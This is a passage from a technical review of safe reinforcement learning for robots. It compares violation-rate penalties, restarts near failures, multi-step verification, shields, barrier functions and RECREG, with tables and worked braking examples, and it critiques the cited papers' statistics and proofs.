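where the bracketed term is 1 for a violating input and 0 otherwise. The violation rate is the special case in which $\rho$ is the same everywhere. PREMAP2 lets the user supply a different density, which helps if somebody knows it. For a robot, the obvious source is a record of past runs, but consecutive readings are nearly identical, so 10,000 readings from one drive contain far less information than 10,000 independent ones. The density also changes when the robot moves to another building or an engineer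 retrains the policy.

Volume and frequency can rank two networks differently. One network may fail in 5 per cent of the region, at combinations of readings that no real room produces, while another fails in 0.1 per cent, right in front of ordinary walls. Marzari and colleagues propose choosing between networks by their violation rates, which would favour the second even though it would fail more often in use. The violation rate has the advantage of counting mistakes that no test run has exposed, because it doesn't depend on where the robot was driven. An engineer choosing a network for a particular building would also want to know the frequency.

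## Does training against these properties make agents safer?

Marchesini and colleagues subtract an estimate of the violation rate from the reward during training, so the agent scores lower where its network tends to pick forbidden actions. In the training environments, agents with this *violation penalty* ended up breaking the properties less, on average, than agents with an ordinary cost penalty. In the first experiments, the difference was small compared with the variation between runs, and the trained networks still broke most of the properties in a large part of the region.

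### How the penalty works

At each step, the program finds the properties whose pre-conditions contain the agent's current state and estimates the current network's violation rate by sampling from those regions. The agent then receives

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \hat v_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward and $\hat v_t$ is the estimated violation rate, or 0 if no property applies.

A cost penalty is the same for every collision, whereas the violation penalty is larger for a widespread mistake than for a rare one. The violation rate for the front-collision rule averaged 81 per cent in the ten partly trained networks that Marchesini and colleagues used to test their sampling. At that rate, the penalty for driving into a wall is about 0.81 if no other rule applies. At a violation rate of 23 per cent, it is 0.23.

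The agent can also lose reward without hitting anything. The 2023 paper calculates the penalty for any state inside a pre-condition. A robot with a front reading of 0.04 therefore loses 0.81 even if it turns away correctly, because the penalty depends on what the network would do across the region, not on the action the robot has just taken. PPO treats the penalty as part of the reward and attributes some of it to earlier actions. This gives the agent a reason to avoid states where its network is unreliable, but it doesn't single out the wrong action once the agent is there. CROP and the version in Marzari's thesis calculate the penalty only when the cost signal marks a state as unsafe, which ties it to an actual failure.

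For a small collected box, the violation penalty may not differ much from a cost of 0 or 1, because a network often ranks the same action highest throughout the box, which puts the violation rate close to 0 or 1. The two penalties differ most when the agent crashes while exploring. If it randomly tries "forward" but its top-ranked action nearby is "left", the cost is 1 and the violation penalty is almost 0. Intermediate violation penalties are more possible in large hand-written regions and merged boxes.

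The violation penalty also breaks an assumption behind most reinforcement learning algorithms, that the reward depends only on the current state and action (the *Markov property*). The same collision receives a smaller penalty after the network has improved, and under CROP the penalty can also depend on which properties the program has collected earlier in the episode. The agent therefore has to predict a penalty that depends on information it can't fully observe. Marzari's thesis analyses this problem and addresses it by adding information to the agent's state.

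### What happens to the best policy

Marchesini and colleagues argue that a penalty can leave the best policy unchanged, because it doesn't exclude any policies as a constraint does. This is true if the policy with the highest reward already satisfies every property. Call that policy $\pi^*$, and let $J_v$ be the expected total after subtracting the penalty. For any other policy $\pi$,

$$J_v(\pi) \;\le\; J_r(\pi) \;\le\; J_r(\pi^*) \;=\; J_v(\pi^*).$$

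The violation penalty can only lower a policy's total, and it doesn't lower the total of $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ stays in first place. An ordinary cost penalty has the same effect if $\pi^*$ incurs no cost, and so does a cost budget that $\pi^*$ already meets, so the violation penalty has no special advantage in this respect.

In the navigation tasks, the penalty has to change which policy is best, as Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The robot can pass through some of the simulated obstacles, so the fastest route to the target may go through one. The penalty has to make that route earn less reward than going around the obstacle.

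A penalty that shrinks as the network improves may fail to deter the last few violations. Suppose a detour takes 20 extra steps, each of which reduces the reward by 0.001, as in Amir and colleagues' setup. Ignoring the discount, the detour reduces the reward by 0.02. Driving through the obstacle instead means three steps in unsafe states. With a penalty of 1 per unsafe step, the shortcut reduces the reward by 3, so the detour is better. But if the network takes such shortcuts in only 0.5 per cent of the region, the penalty falls to 0.005 per step, or 0.015 in total, and the shortcut becomes worthwhile. The best policy under this penalty could therefore retain some rare collisions. A larger weight on the penalty would lower the violation rate at which this happens, and Marchesini and colleagues ran additional experiments with a weighting term.

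### Results with hand-written properties

Marchesini and colleagues ran their main experiments in simulated arenas four metres square, with up to 500 steps per episode. Some arenas had fixed, box-shaped obstacles, and others had cylinders moving towards random positions at constant speed. The moving obstacles could come to rest on the robot's target, so the robot sometimes had to wait. In one version a collision ended the episode, and in the other the robot could drive through the obstacle but received a cost signal.

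They trained ten networks with each of four methods in the drive-through arenas: PPO with no penalty, PPO with a cost penalty, PPO with the violation penalty, and constrained PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. The cost budget for constrained PPO was the average cost of the agents trained with the cost penalty. After training, the exact counter ProVe measured the fraction of each of the three collision regions where each network violated the safety property. The table adds up the three average violation rates, so the worst possible result is 3.

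| Method | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Cost penalty | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Constrained PPO | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Violation penalty | 1.11 | 0.31 |

Marchesini and colleagues print 1.21 for constrained PPO among fixed obstacles, but their three rates, 0.19, 0.43 and 0.55, add up to 1.17.

The violation penalty has the lowest sum in both columns, but the runs varied widely. Among fixed obstacles, the rate for the front rule was 0.27 with the cost penalty and 0.23 with the violation penalty, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.09. The differences for the left and right rules were also smaller than their standard deviations. If the errors for the three rules are independent, the difference between the two sums of ten-run averages is 0.10 with a standard error of about 0.14, so it could easily be chance. Among moving obstacles, the difference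 is 0.13 with a standard error of about 0.09, which is stronger but still weak evidence of a real difference.

Results for individual rules were also more mixed than the average suggests. With moving obstacles, the violation penalty did better than the cost penalty on the front and right rules and slightly worse on the left one. Constrained PPO had by far the lowest rate for the front rule, at 0.08 compared with 0.22 for the violation penalty. But constrained PPO didn't learn to navigate among moving obstacles, and a robot that rarely drives forward will score well on a rule against driving forward.

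The violation penalty avoided that trade-off. Marchesini and colleagues found that agents trained with it succeeded about as often as agents trained with the cost penalty, or more often, and had similar or lower collision costs. Agents trained using PPO without a penalty reached the most targets but had the highest collision costs. In the arenas where a collision ended the episode, agents trained with the violation penalty reached at least as many targets as the others. Marchesini and colleagues also tried the penalty with a value-based algorithm, which scores actions directly, but PPO gave better results.

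### Fractions or percentages

In the two robot papers of 2023, an entry such as 0.23 almost certainly means 23 per cent, not 0.23 per cent, though neither paper makes this clear. Marchesini and colleagues give no unit, and the caption of the corresponding table in the CROP paper refers to "percentage values".

The violation values in Marchesini and colleagues' table appear to be fractions. The text reports that the violation penalty improved the violation rate at the end of training by about 2.2 and 4.6 per cent over the cost penalty. Averaged over the three rules, the differences in the table are 0.033 and 0.043. If these are fractions, they equal 3.3 and 4.3 percentage points, which is close to the differences in the text, though the text uses sampled estimates. They would be about a hundred times too small as percentages. The thesis also defines the violation value as a ratio, with 0.5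 meaning that half the sampled states break the property.

The results for PPO without a penalty support the same conclusion. Networks from the middle of training broke the rules in about three quarters of the region. If the entries were percentages, PPO would have reduced that share to less than half of one per cent, even though it had no incentive to avoid obstacles and caused the most collisions of the four methods.

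The networks trained with the violation penalty broke the designer's rules in an average of 37 per cent of each region with fixed obstacles and 10 per cent with moving ones. The exact check proved them unsafe by those rules. No method produced ten networks that all satisfied even one of the three properties.

A robot trained in rooms gets little practice with combinations of readings that no room produces, so its network can behave badly on them without causing a collision in the arena. These rates therefore don't mean that the robot crashed on a third of its approaches to a wall, and a lower rate doesn't prove that it collides less. Both 2023 papers treat fewer violations as fewer collisions, but only the cost recorded while the robot drives can confirm that.

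### Results with collected properties

CROP, which builds its properties from failures in the current episode, outperformed the cost penalty more clearly. Marzari and colleagues again trained ten networks per method, this time with only drive-through obstacles. An exact verifier checked the trained networks against five hand-written properties, so the worst possible sum is 5.

| Method | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
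|---|---|---|
| Cost penalty | 2.58 | 2.17 |
| Constrained PPO | 2.22 | 2.03 |
| Violation penalty, hand-written properties | 1.89 | 1.83 |
| Violation penalty, CROP | 1.74 | 1.66 |

CROP's sums are 0.84 and 0.51 lower than those of the cost penalty. Both differences are about five times their standard errors if the errors for the five rules are independent, and still more than twice their standard errors if the errors are perfectly correlated. Hand-written properties also did better than the cost penalty, by 0.69 and 0.34. This experiment is therefore stronger evidence for penalising violations than the one by Marchesini and colleagues.

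It is much less certain that collected properties are better than hand-written ones. The differences between the two are 0.15 with fixed obstacles and 0.17 with moving ones, and their standard errors are about 0.17 and 0.12. In both environments, CROP did better on the front rule and the two diagonal rules but slightly worse on the left and right rules.

The final check favoured the agents in the hand-written group, because they had trained on the kind of rules it used, while the CROP agents had trained on boxes from their own crashes. Even a draw would have been a respectable result for CROP. Its networks still broke the rules in an average of 35 per cent of each region with fixed obstacles and 33 per cent with moving ones.

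Marzari and colleagues use the violation rate to calculate reductions in "collisions", such as 11,200 fewer among moving obstacles. Each "collision" is a sampled input for which the network picked a forbidden action, not a crash, so twice as many samples would have doubled the count for the same networks. Marchesini and colleagues more accurately call their equivalent figures "unsafe policy decisions".

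The measured costs are better evidence of actual safety. With fixed obstacles, the CROP agents collided least during training and reached the most targets. With moving obstacles, their success and cost were better than or comparable to the other methods'. Constrained PPO stayed within its cost budget of 5 for fixed obstacles and 12 for moving ones, but reached the fewest targets.

Neither 2023 comparison separates the effect of the violation rate from the effect of the knowledge that goes into the rules. The cost penalty in these experiments responds only to collisions, so it gives the agent less information than the violation penalty does. A designer who knows that 0.05 is too close could instead assign a cost of 1 whenever the robot drives forward at a lower reading, even if it doesn't hit anything. This would use the same rule without sampling a region. If it worked as well as the violation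 penalty, most of the benefit would come from telling the agent where danger begins.

Training an agent on one set of properties doesn't necessarily improve its behaviour on another. It may have done so for CROP because its boxes and the hand-written rules both describe collisions with nearby obstacles. A designer whose properties cover unrelated dangers shouldn't expect the same improvement.

### Drones and standard benchmarks

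Marchesini and colleagues also used the violation penalty in Safe-DroneRun, the standard drone task where they used fixed-size boxes around failures. They kept the settings from the navigation experiments and again ran each method ten times. The violation penalty gave the best balance of reward and cost, while constrained PPO struggled to stay within its cost budget of 20.

This result is encouraging but harder to explain than those from navigation. In such small boxes the violation rate should often be close to 0 or 1, so the method may have helped mainly because the agent didn't receive the full penalty for mistakes it made while exploring. The published evidence consists of training curves, with no exact check of the trained networks, so it shows an advantage but doesn't prove anything about the drone's policy.

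The 2025 journal article by Marzari and colleagues extends the comparison to more tasks and stronger competitors. According to the thesis, it adds simulated locomotion tasks from SafeMuJoCo, tasks from SafetyGym in which agents move around hazards, and two methods, RCPO and P3O. RCPO uses a Lagrange multiplier to set the size of a penalty on the reward, while P3O is a more recent version of PPO with a penalty for exceeding the cost budget. The journal article reports that agents with a violation penalty reached fewer unsafe states and performed better than existing methods. In the thesis, exact checks of the finished networks also found the lowest violation values for these agents. These results make it less likely that the advantage found in 2023 depended on one robot or on weak competitors.

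The extended study derives its limit on the sampling error from the Chernoff bound, a standard result about sums of independent random events. Because a violation rate $v$ can't exceed 1, the bound gives

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat v - v| \ge t\bigr) \le 2e^{-mt^2/3}$$

for $m$ samples. With 10,000 samples, the estimate is within 3.3 percentage points of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.4 points for the same sample, so the estimate is better than this guarantee suggests. Either margin is good enough for training when the true rate is around 35 per cent. To guarantee one percentage point with the Chernoff bound, the program would need about 110,000 samples.

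### More practice where the agent failed

A penalty discourages mistakes but doesn't give the agent more practice at avoiding them. An agent that has crashed in a narrow passage may start its next hundred episodes somewhere else. The method in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) sometimes starts episodes near earlier failures instead. After a failure, the program draws a box around the preceding state and stores it as a *retrain area*. Each new episode starts in one of these areas with probability $p$, and otherwise uses the normal starting distribution. The probability falls as training continues. It is the ε in the method's name, but is written $p$ here to avoid confusion with the size of a neighbourhood.

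The program merges two retrain areas if, for every input, their lower bounds and their upper bounds each differ by at most a threshold. Unlike CROP's rule, this doesn't require defining which readings are dangerously close. The areas also remain available in later episodes, but the method requires a simulator that can place the agent in a chosen state.

Changing where episodes start could in principle disrupt training. The algorithm estimates how good a new policy will be from data collected with the old one, and that estimate has an error. The paper shows that, with restarts, the error is at most

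$$\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\bigl[(1-p)\,k + p\,k'\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the policy has changed and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The numbers $k$ and $k'$ are the largest differences an action can make to the expected reward, compared with the policy's average behaviour, after starting normally and in a retrain area respectively. The retrain areas are part of the normal starting region, so $k'$ can't be larger than $k$, and the limit is no worse than without restarts. This is a result about reward under the mixed starting distribution, so it doesn't guarantee fewer violations. The paper also acknowledges that such theory doesn't strictly hold for most practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms.

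The experiments are larger than those with the violation penalty, with 50 runs per method and 1,600 in total. They use PPO and an older related algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), each with and without a cost budget. In two tasks, the simulated robots Hopper and HalfCheetah must run without exceeding a speed limit. The other tasks are operating a small power grid without overloads and driving a robot among obstacles. The table gives the share of training steps in which the versions with a budget violated their constraint.

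| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Power grid | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 57% | 33% | 44% | 46% |
| The same with restarts | 4% | 0% | 59% | 44% |
| Constrained TRPO | 51% | 17% | 58% | 64% |
| The same with restarts | 25% | 0% | 79% | 56% |

Restarts helped greatly with the speed limits and a little in navigation, but made violations on the power grid more frequent. The paper attributes this to retraining while the grid is unstable, and says the agents with restarts eventually learned to manage the grid better than those without. The grid's behaviour is so non-linear that states close to a failure may not be dangerous, so for this task the method restarts from the exact failed state instead of from a box of states around it.

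Fewer violations during training didn't always produce a better final agent. All the versions with a budget eventually met it. On the two running tasks, those without restarts finished with higher rewards, possibly because breaking the limit during training had let them explore more. Restarts therefore make most sense where violations during training do real harm, although such training can't easily take place outside a simulator. In navigation without a budget, restarts gave PPO both a lower cost and a higher reward. They also helped TRPO learn to avoid collisions sooner and earn more reward, but its average cost ended up the same as without them.

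The paper also used exact verification to check the trained navigation policies in three retrain areas. Policies trained with restarts had the lower average violation rate in 10 of 12 comparisons. For PPO without a budget, for example, restarts reduced the rate in the third area from 0.59 to 0.22 per cent. The highest rate for any method was 1 per cent, far below the rates in the 2023 experiments. But these areas are small boxes around recorded failures, and the hand-written regions cover far more combinations of readings. The areas also came from training runs with restarts, so the agents trained that way had already practised in situations like those tested.

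*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) starts from a verification method that samples the agent's runs and separates behaviour known to be safe from behaviour that is still unknown. The resulting bounds on the probability of a violation may be loose if a disturbance can push the agent into states it has barely explored. The paper proposes scenario generation as a remedy. Practice in these states could expose weaknesses before the first crash, whereas ε-retrain can return an agent only to places where it has already failed. But many barely explored states may be harmless, and practice there would do little for safety.

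## What can a check of single decisions miss?

A network can satisfy every one-step property and still drive a robot into a wall, because a one-step check doesn't track the robot's motion across decisions. Suppose a robot observes its speed, in metres per step, and the gap to the wall ahead. At each step it either keeps its speed or brakes, which lowers the speed by 0.1 before the robot moves. The designer forbids keeping speed whenever the gap is 0.4 metres or less.

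| Step | Gap | Speed | Action | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | keep speed | does not apply |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | brake | satisfied |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | brake | satisfied |
| 4 | 0 | – | – | collision |

A verifier could correctly prove that this network brakes at every input in the region. But braking from a speed of 0.4 takes 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 metres, so at a gap of 0.4 metres no action avoids the wall. The robot made its mistake earlier, when it kept its speed at a gap of 0.8 metres. Braking there would have stopped it with 0.2 metres to spare.

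A better property can close this gap. Let $g$ be the gap, $v$ the speed and $D(v)$ the braking distance, and call a state recoverable if $g > D(v)$. The designer then permits the robot to keep its speed only if

$$g - v > D(v),$$

which means that the next state is recoverable too. Braking in a recoverable state also leads to a recoverable state. A robot that starts in such a state and follows the rule therefore never hits the wall, however long it drives. A one-step check is enough here because every permitted action keeps the robot in the same set of states, but finding such a set requires a model of how the robot moves.

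The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues points out that small errors can also add up over many steps. For example, a round robot with a radius of 13.5 centimetres, like the Turtlebot, might be driving beside a wall with 10 centimetres to spare. If it heads 5 degrees too far towards the wall, each 5-centimetre step brings it 0.44 centimetres closer, and it touches the wall on the 23rd step. Even then, the beam pointing straight ahead measures more than 1.5 metres. The three hand-written rules of Marchesini and colleagues forbid driving forward only when the front is blocked, so this robot breaks none of them.

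Rare mistakes also accumulate over a run. If a network made an unsafe decision at one step in a thousand, independently of the other steps, 39 per cent of 500-step runs would contain at least one. In one of the SAFEADAPT tests, a few unsafe states were enough to make most trajectories unsafe.

### Violations that no run reaches

A network can also violate a property only at inputs that the agent never receives. Yang and colleagues tested Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. One of its inputs is the ratio of packets sent to packets received. They found that its output didn't stay stable when this ratio fell below 1. But they acknowledge that this can't happen, because the computer would have to receive more packets than it sent.

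Other inputs are physically possible, but the agent's behaviour keeps it away from them. If the braking robot always started far from the wall and never went faster than 0.1 metres per step, it could stop within one step, and keeping its speed at a gap of 0.4 would be harmless. A trajectory check from those starting states would prove the robot safe even if the one-step check failed. The proof would no longer apply if the robot started at a higher speed.

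A lack of crashes in tests is weak evidence that an agent cannot reach a violation. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 networks for Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task, and examined the five best. These five had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a solver found unsafe decisions in all of them. In a further experiment, the same networks collided at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. If those are shares of trials, a network with a rate of 0.33 per cent has a 72 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

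### The last action before a crash

Properties drawn from failures usually record the wrong decision when the mistake came earlier. In the braking example, the last action before the collision was to brake, at a gap of 0.1 and a speed of 0.3. CROP would build a property that forbids braking there, although braking was the best action left, and would record nothing about the earlier decision at 0.8. A penalty for violating this property would then teach the robot not to brake in front of walls.

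Yang and colleagues' training method, Reintrainer, passes part of the penalty back to earlier steps. If a violation with a penalty of 1 ends the run, the step before it gets a penalty of $\mu$, the one before that $\mu^2$, and so on, where $\mu$ is less than 1. This gives the agent some reason to avoid the approach as well as the crash. But with $\mu = 0.5$, the three decisions in the example would get penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the actual mistake would be penalised less than the two correct decisions to brake.

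A designer could find the mistake with a simulator that can restart from a chosen state. A program would go back one step at a time from the crash and try the other actions, each followed by the safest known behaviour, until one of them avoided the wall. In the example, it would find no escape at steps 3 and 2 but would find one at step 1, so the new property would forbid keeping speed there. This takes many more simulated runs than copying the last state and action, and the result depends on how accurate the simulator is.

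### Checking several steps at once

A verifier can check a sequence of decisions if it has a formula for how each state leads to the next. Reinfier, the verification tool by Yang and colleagues, *unrolls* the policy by making one copy of the network for each step and linking the copies through such a formula. Let $I$ describe the permitted starting states, $T$ the possible transitions from one state to the next, and $Q$ the requirement on the network's output. Leaving out the general limits on the inputs, the property for $k$ steps is

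$$I(x_0) \;\text{ and }\; T(x_i, x_{i+1}) \text{ for } i = 0, \dots, k-2 \;\Longrightarrow\; Q(f(x_i)) \text{ for } i = 0, \dots, k-1.$$

In *bounded model checking*, the program proves this for one step, then two, then three. If we added the condition that the gap stays above zero, the program would find the crash in the braking example after three decisions. A successful check up to $k$ steps proves nothing about step $k+1$.

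Reinfier can sometimes remove that limit with *k-induction*. It first proves the property for $k$ steps from the starting states. It then tries to prove that, for any $k+1$ consecutive states, if the property holds in the first $k$, it also holds in the last. If both proofs succeed, the property holds for runs of any length. The second proof may fail because of a sequence of states that no real run contains, and excluding that sequence may require a larger $k$.

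The computation required rises quickly because the unrolled network is $k$ times as large as the original. For the Turtlebot network of Amir and colleagues, checking ten steps raises the number of possible ReLU cases from about 4.3 billion to about $2 \times 10^{96}$. Solvers avoid checking most of these cases, but Yang and colleagues still list long verification times as a limitation. Reinfier also can't handle randomness or an unknown environment by itself when checking properties over several steps. A designer has to supply a model of the environment, and can account for random effects by allowing every possible outcome.

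In the Aurora tests, this model is very simple. The network receives the last ten measurements, and at each step a new one replaces the oldest. The new measurement can take any value within set limits, so nobody has to predict how the internet will respond. Such formulas are still easy to get wrong. An earlier tool, whiRL, had reported a proof that Aurora would not maintain or increase its sending rate indefinitely under heavy packet loss. Reinfier found a counterexample, and whiRL's developers confirmed that their result was wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute the error to an incorrect encoding of the property.

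*Reachability analysis* starts with a set of possible initial states, calculates a set that contains every state the robot could be in after one step, and repeats this for later steps. If none of the sets contains a collision, the robot is safe over that period. Marzari and colleagues explain in their survey that these sets become more conservative as the time horizon grows, because each one includes some states that the robot can't reach. If every step made the set 10 per cent wider than necessary, it would be about 117 times as wide as necessary after 50 steps. Splitting the initial set reduces the error but requires more calculations.

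Some safety rules concern the order or timing of events, and designers can write these in *temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One of its rules requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. To check such a rule, a program translates it into an *automaton*, a small machine that tracks what has happened so far. The automaton for this rule has 31 states, so combining it with a model of the game can produce up to 31 versions of every game state. More complicated rules can make the combined model exponentially larger.

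All these checks need known dynamics or a safe approximation of them. The survey finds no standard benchmarks for trajectory checks, so no equivalent of the verifier competition shows which tools scale best.

### Shielding only where verification failed

Trajectory checks can reject a network before use, but they don't correct unsafe actions while the robot is driving. A *shield* checks each action against a formal rule as the robot drives and replaces any action that breaks the rule. Corsi and colleagues built a shield that eliminated collisions in Particle World. It changed 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, but because it had to check all of them, an episode took 31 to 40 times as long to compute as without a shield.

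The verification-guided shield uses known unsafe regions to avoid most of these checks. ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes that appear safe or unsafe. Marabou then tries to prove the property in every box that appears safe, and any box with a counterexample joins the unsafe ones. In Particle World, this produced about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, so a clustering program merges them into fewer, larger ones. A merged box may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary. While the agent runs, the system looks up whether the current input lies in an unsafe box and calls the shield only if it does.

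| | Particle World | Mapless navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Computation with the full shield | 31.1 to 40.0 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Steps on which the guided shield ran | 28.6 to 44.5% | 1.3 to 61.7% |
| Computation with the guided shield | 13.1 to 21.5 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The saving is large, but the lookup also takes time. One navigation network needed the shield on only 2.1 per cent of its steps and still took 1.8 times as long as without a shield. Judging by the full shield's running time, those calls should have added only about 7 per cent, so checking the boxes presumably took most of the remaining extra time. Whether the slowdown matters depends on the hardware, since a very short calculation may be fast enough for a slow robot even if it takes 20 times as long.

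Verifying each Particle World network with Marabou took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours on a computing cluster, while the other steps in preparing the shield took minutes. Corsi and colleagues skipped this formal verification for mapless navigation to save time, so the only guarantee there is the probabilistic one from ε-ProVe.

Even with full verification, the guided shield can fail to prevent a crash like the one in the braking example. If the verified property covers only immediate violations, the region around a gap of 0.8 counts as safe, and the shield stays off while the robot keeps its speed. The shield first runs at a gap of 0.4, when no safe action is left. A full shield that accounts for future steps would have intervened earlier. To provide the same protection, the verified property must also forbid actions that lead to states from which the shield can't recover. The designer could derive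 this property from the model of the environment's dynamics that the shield already requires. The shield also doesn't necessarily choose the safe action that is best for the task.

### Barrier functions from unsafe regions

Changing the robot's speed slightly can be enough to avoid a collision, so replacing the whole action is often unnecessary. A *control barrier function* $h$ gives each state a number that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. In their 2025 paper on barrier functions, Marzari and colleagues use

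$$h = \lVert p - p_{\text{obs}} \rVert^2 - d_{\text{safe}}^2,$$

where $p$ is the robot's position, $p_{\text{obs}}$ the obstacle's and $d_{\text{safe}}$ the distance to keep. The controller must satisfy $\dot h + \alpha h \ge 0$, where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is taken here to be a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but ever more slowly.

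For a robot driving straight at an obstacle a distance $D$ away, this limits the speed to

$$v \le \frac{\alpha\,(D^2 - d_{\text{safe}}^2)}{2D}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second and a safe distance of 0.2 metres, the speed limit is 0.48 metres per second at one metre, 0.15 at 0.4 metres and zero at 0.2. If the policy chooses a higher speed, the program solves a small optimisation problem to find the smallest change in speed and turning rate that meets the condition. This prevents the crash in the braking example if the robot can change speed instantly. A robot that takes longer to change speed also needs a controller that accounts for its inertia. Marzari and colleagues add one for their aquatic drone, using a detailed model of its motion in water.

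The known unsafe regions are supposed to determine where the robot needs extra distance. The designers define a neighbourhood by hand around each failure from training, and ε-ProVe finds the parts of it where the trained network behaves unsafely. The formula sets $d_{\text{safe}}$ to the larger of a fixed margin and the squared distance from the robot to the centre of an unsafe area. As printed, this seems backwards, because a robot two metres from the centre would have to stay four metres from every obstacle, while one at the centre would need only the fixed margin.

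The argument that the resulting set is safe is also incomplete. Marzari and colleagues remove the unsafe parts from each neighbourhood and conclude that the remainder suits a barrier function. But a barrier function also requires that from every state in the set, some action keeps the robot in the set. Their procedure would keep the state with a gap of 0.4 and a speed of 0.4 because the network correctly brakes there, even though no action prevents the crash.

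The experiments are still encouraging. Marzari and colleagues trained networks with three versions of PPO for a simulated Turtlebot and for the aquatic drone, and tested them over 100 trajectories. With the barrier layer, none of the networks collided and all reached more targets. On a real Turtlebot, the layer raised the average success rate of three networks from 72.7 to 100 per cent and reduced collisions from 24.9 per cent to zero. If each network drove ten times, that makes 30 runs without a collision, which is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

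These comparisons test the whole layer against no layer, so they don't show how much the unsafe regions add to an ordinary barrier around detected obstacles. The higher success rate is also surprising. Marzari and colleagues say the layer frees robots that get stuck, but a robot standing still at a safe distance already meets the barrier condition, so the smallest correction is zero.

### Keeping a way out

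RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, addresses unavoidable crashes directly. It starts from labels for states that count as harm rather than from mapped unsafe regions. The agent has two policies, one for the task and a backup used only to avoid harm. Before each step, the program estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the backup. If this probability is below a limit $\epsilon_t$, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the backup's action.

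In the braking example, the backup always brakes. Keeping speed at a gap of 0.8 would make a collision certain even if the backup then took over, so the program rejects it. Braking at that gap leads to a safe stop. This works because the program checks whether the backup can still prevent harm after an action, rather than whether the action causes harm immediately.

Goodall and Belardinelli's main safety theorem bounds the probability of harm over the whole run by $\epsilon$, provided that the limits $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$ and the backup's own risk from the start is below $\epsilon$. The proof appears to leave out the risk that the backup takes before the task policy first acts. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and every action in the first state carries a 9 per cent risk. If the first two limits are 0.005 and 0.095, the backup has to act first, and the task policy may then take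 another 9 per cent risk, which brings the total to about 17 per cent. The argument still supports a bound of $2\epsilon$, so halving both the limits and the permitted initial risk would restore the intended guarantee.

How the program estimates the risk depends on what the designer knows:

- If the transition probabilities are known, it calculates the risk exactly, and the guarantee applies from the start of training.
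- If they are unknown, it can estimate them by counting transitions. The guarantee then requires a number of visits to every state-action pair that grows with $(H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|$, where $H$ is the number of steps to look ahead, $\epsilon'$ the permitted error and $|S|$ the number of states. For 20 steps, an error of 0.01 and 1,000 states, this factor is four billion.
- It can also learn the risk directly, without a model. The estimates become reliable only as learning converges, so early mistakes remain possible.

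All three assume that an action's danger becomes apparent within a limited number of steps. This is reasonable for a car that can no longer stop in time or a submarine running out of oxygen.

In all four tests in small simulated worlds, RECREG with known probabilities earned more reward than ProbShield, another shield with a formal guarantee. On a media-streaming task, RECREG scored −21.4 and ProbShield −26.0, but RECREG was safe in 95.1 per cent of runs, slightly below the required 96, while ProbShield was safe in 99.0 per cent. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such shortfalls to measurement error. Part of RECREG's higher reward on this task may come from using more of the permitted risk.

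Seaquest has too many states to list in a table, so RECREG estimates the risk with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures in it. RECREG earned more reward than the other methods tested and kept the violation rate low. With a learned model, however, the safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model, and the program has to simulate many futures before each action.

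## Why might a property hold in another environment?

Trajectory checks, shields and barrier functions need a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, so their guarantees may not hold when the robot moves to another building. A one-step check needs no such model, and its results are therefore easier to reuse. But "the property still holds" can mean four different things.

| What carries over | What that means in the new place | What can undo it |
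|---|---|---|
| The rule | The forbidden action is still harmful throughout the pre-condition | New sensors, a new machine or new hazards |
| The verdict | The unchanged network still satisfies or breaks the property | Any change to the network |
| Measured safety | The agent still collides as rarely as before | A different mix of situations |
| Safety after retraining | The network still satisfies the property after more training | The training itself |

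### The same network in a new place

A proof that a network never drives forward at front readings up to 0.05 depends on the network's weights and a box of inputs, not on the room the robot is in. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues therefore describes one-step properties as evaluated independently of the environment. If the network and the way the robot picks its action stay the same, the proof is as valid in a warehouse as in the training arena. The same is true of a counterexample and of the violation rate.

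Proofs about trajectories are different. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, verify decision-tree policies by computing every state that the agent can reach, one step at a time:

$$S_{i+1} = \{\,T(s, \pi(s)) : s \in S_i\,\}.$$

The formula contains the starting states $S_0$ and the environment's transition function $T$. In one task, MountainCarContinuous, a car has to swing back and forth to escape from a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the method turned an unsafe policy into one that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every standard starting position. A steeper hill would change $T$, so the sets would have to be recomputed. Extra starting positions would also need a new proof. Earlier proofs for this task covered only 15 to 30 per cent of the standard starting positions and implied nothing about the rest.

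A one-step verdict stays true in a new environment, but it can become irrelevant. If a robot there needs twice the distance to turn away from a wall, its network may drive it forward at a reading of 0.08 and into the wall. This would not contradict a proof that covers only readings up to 0.05.

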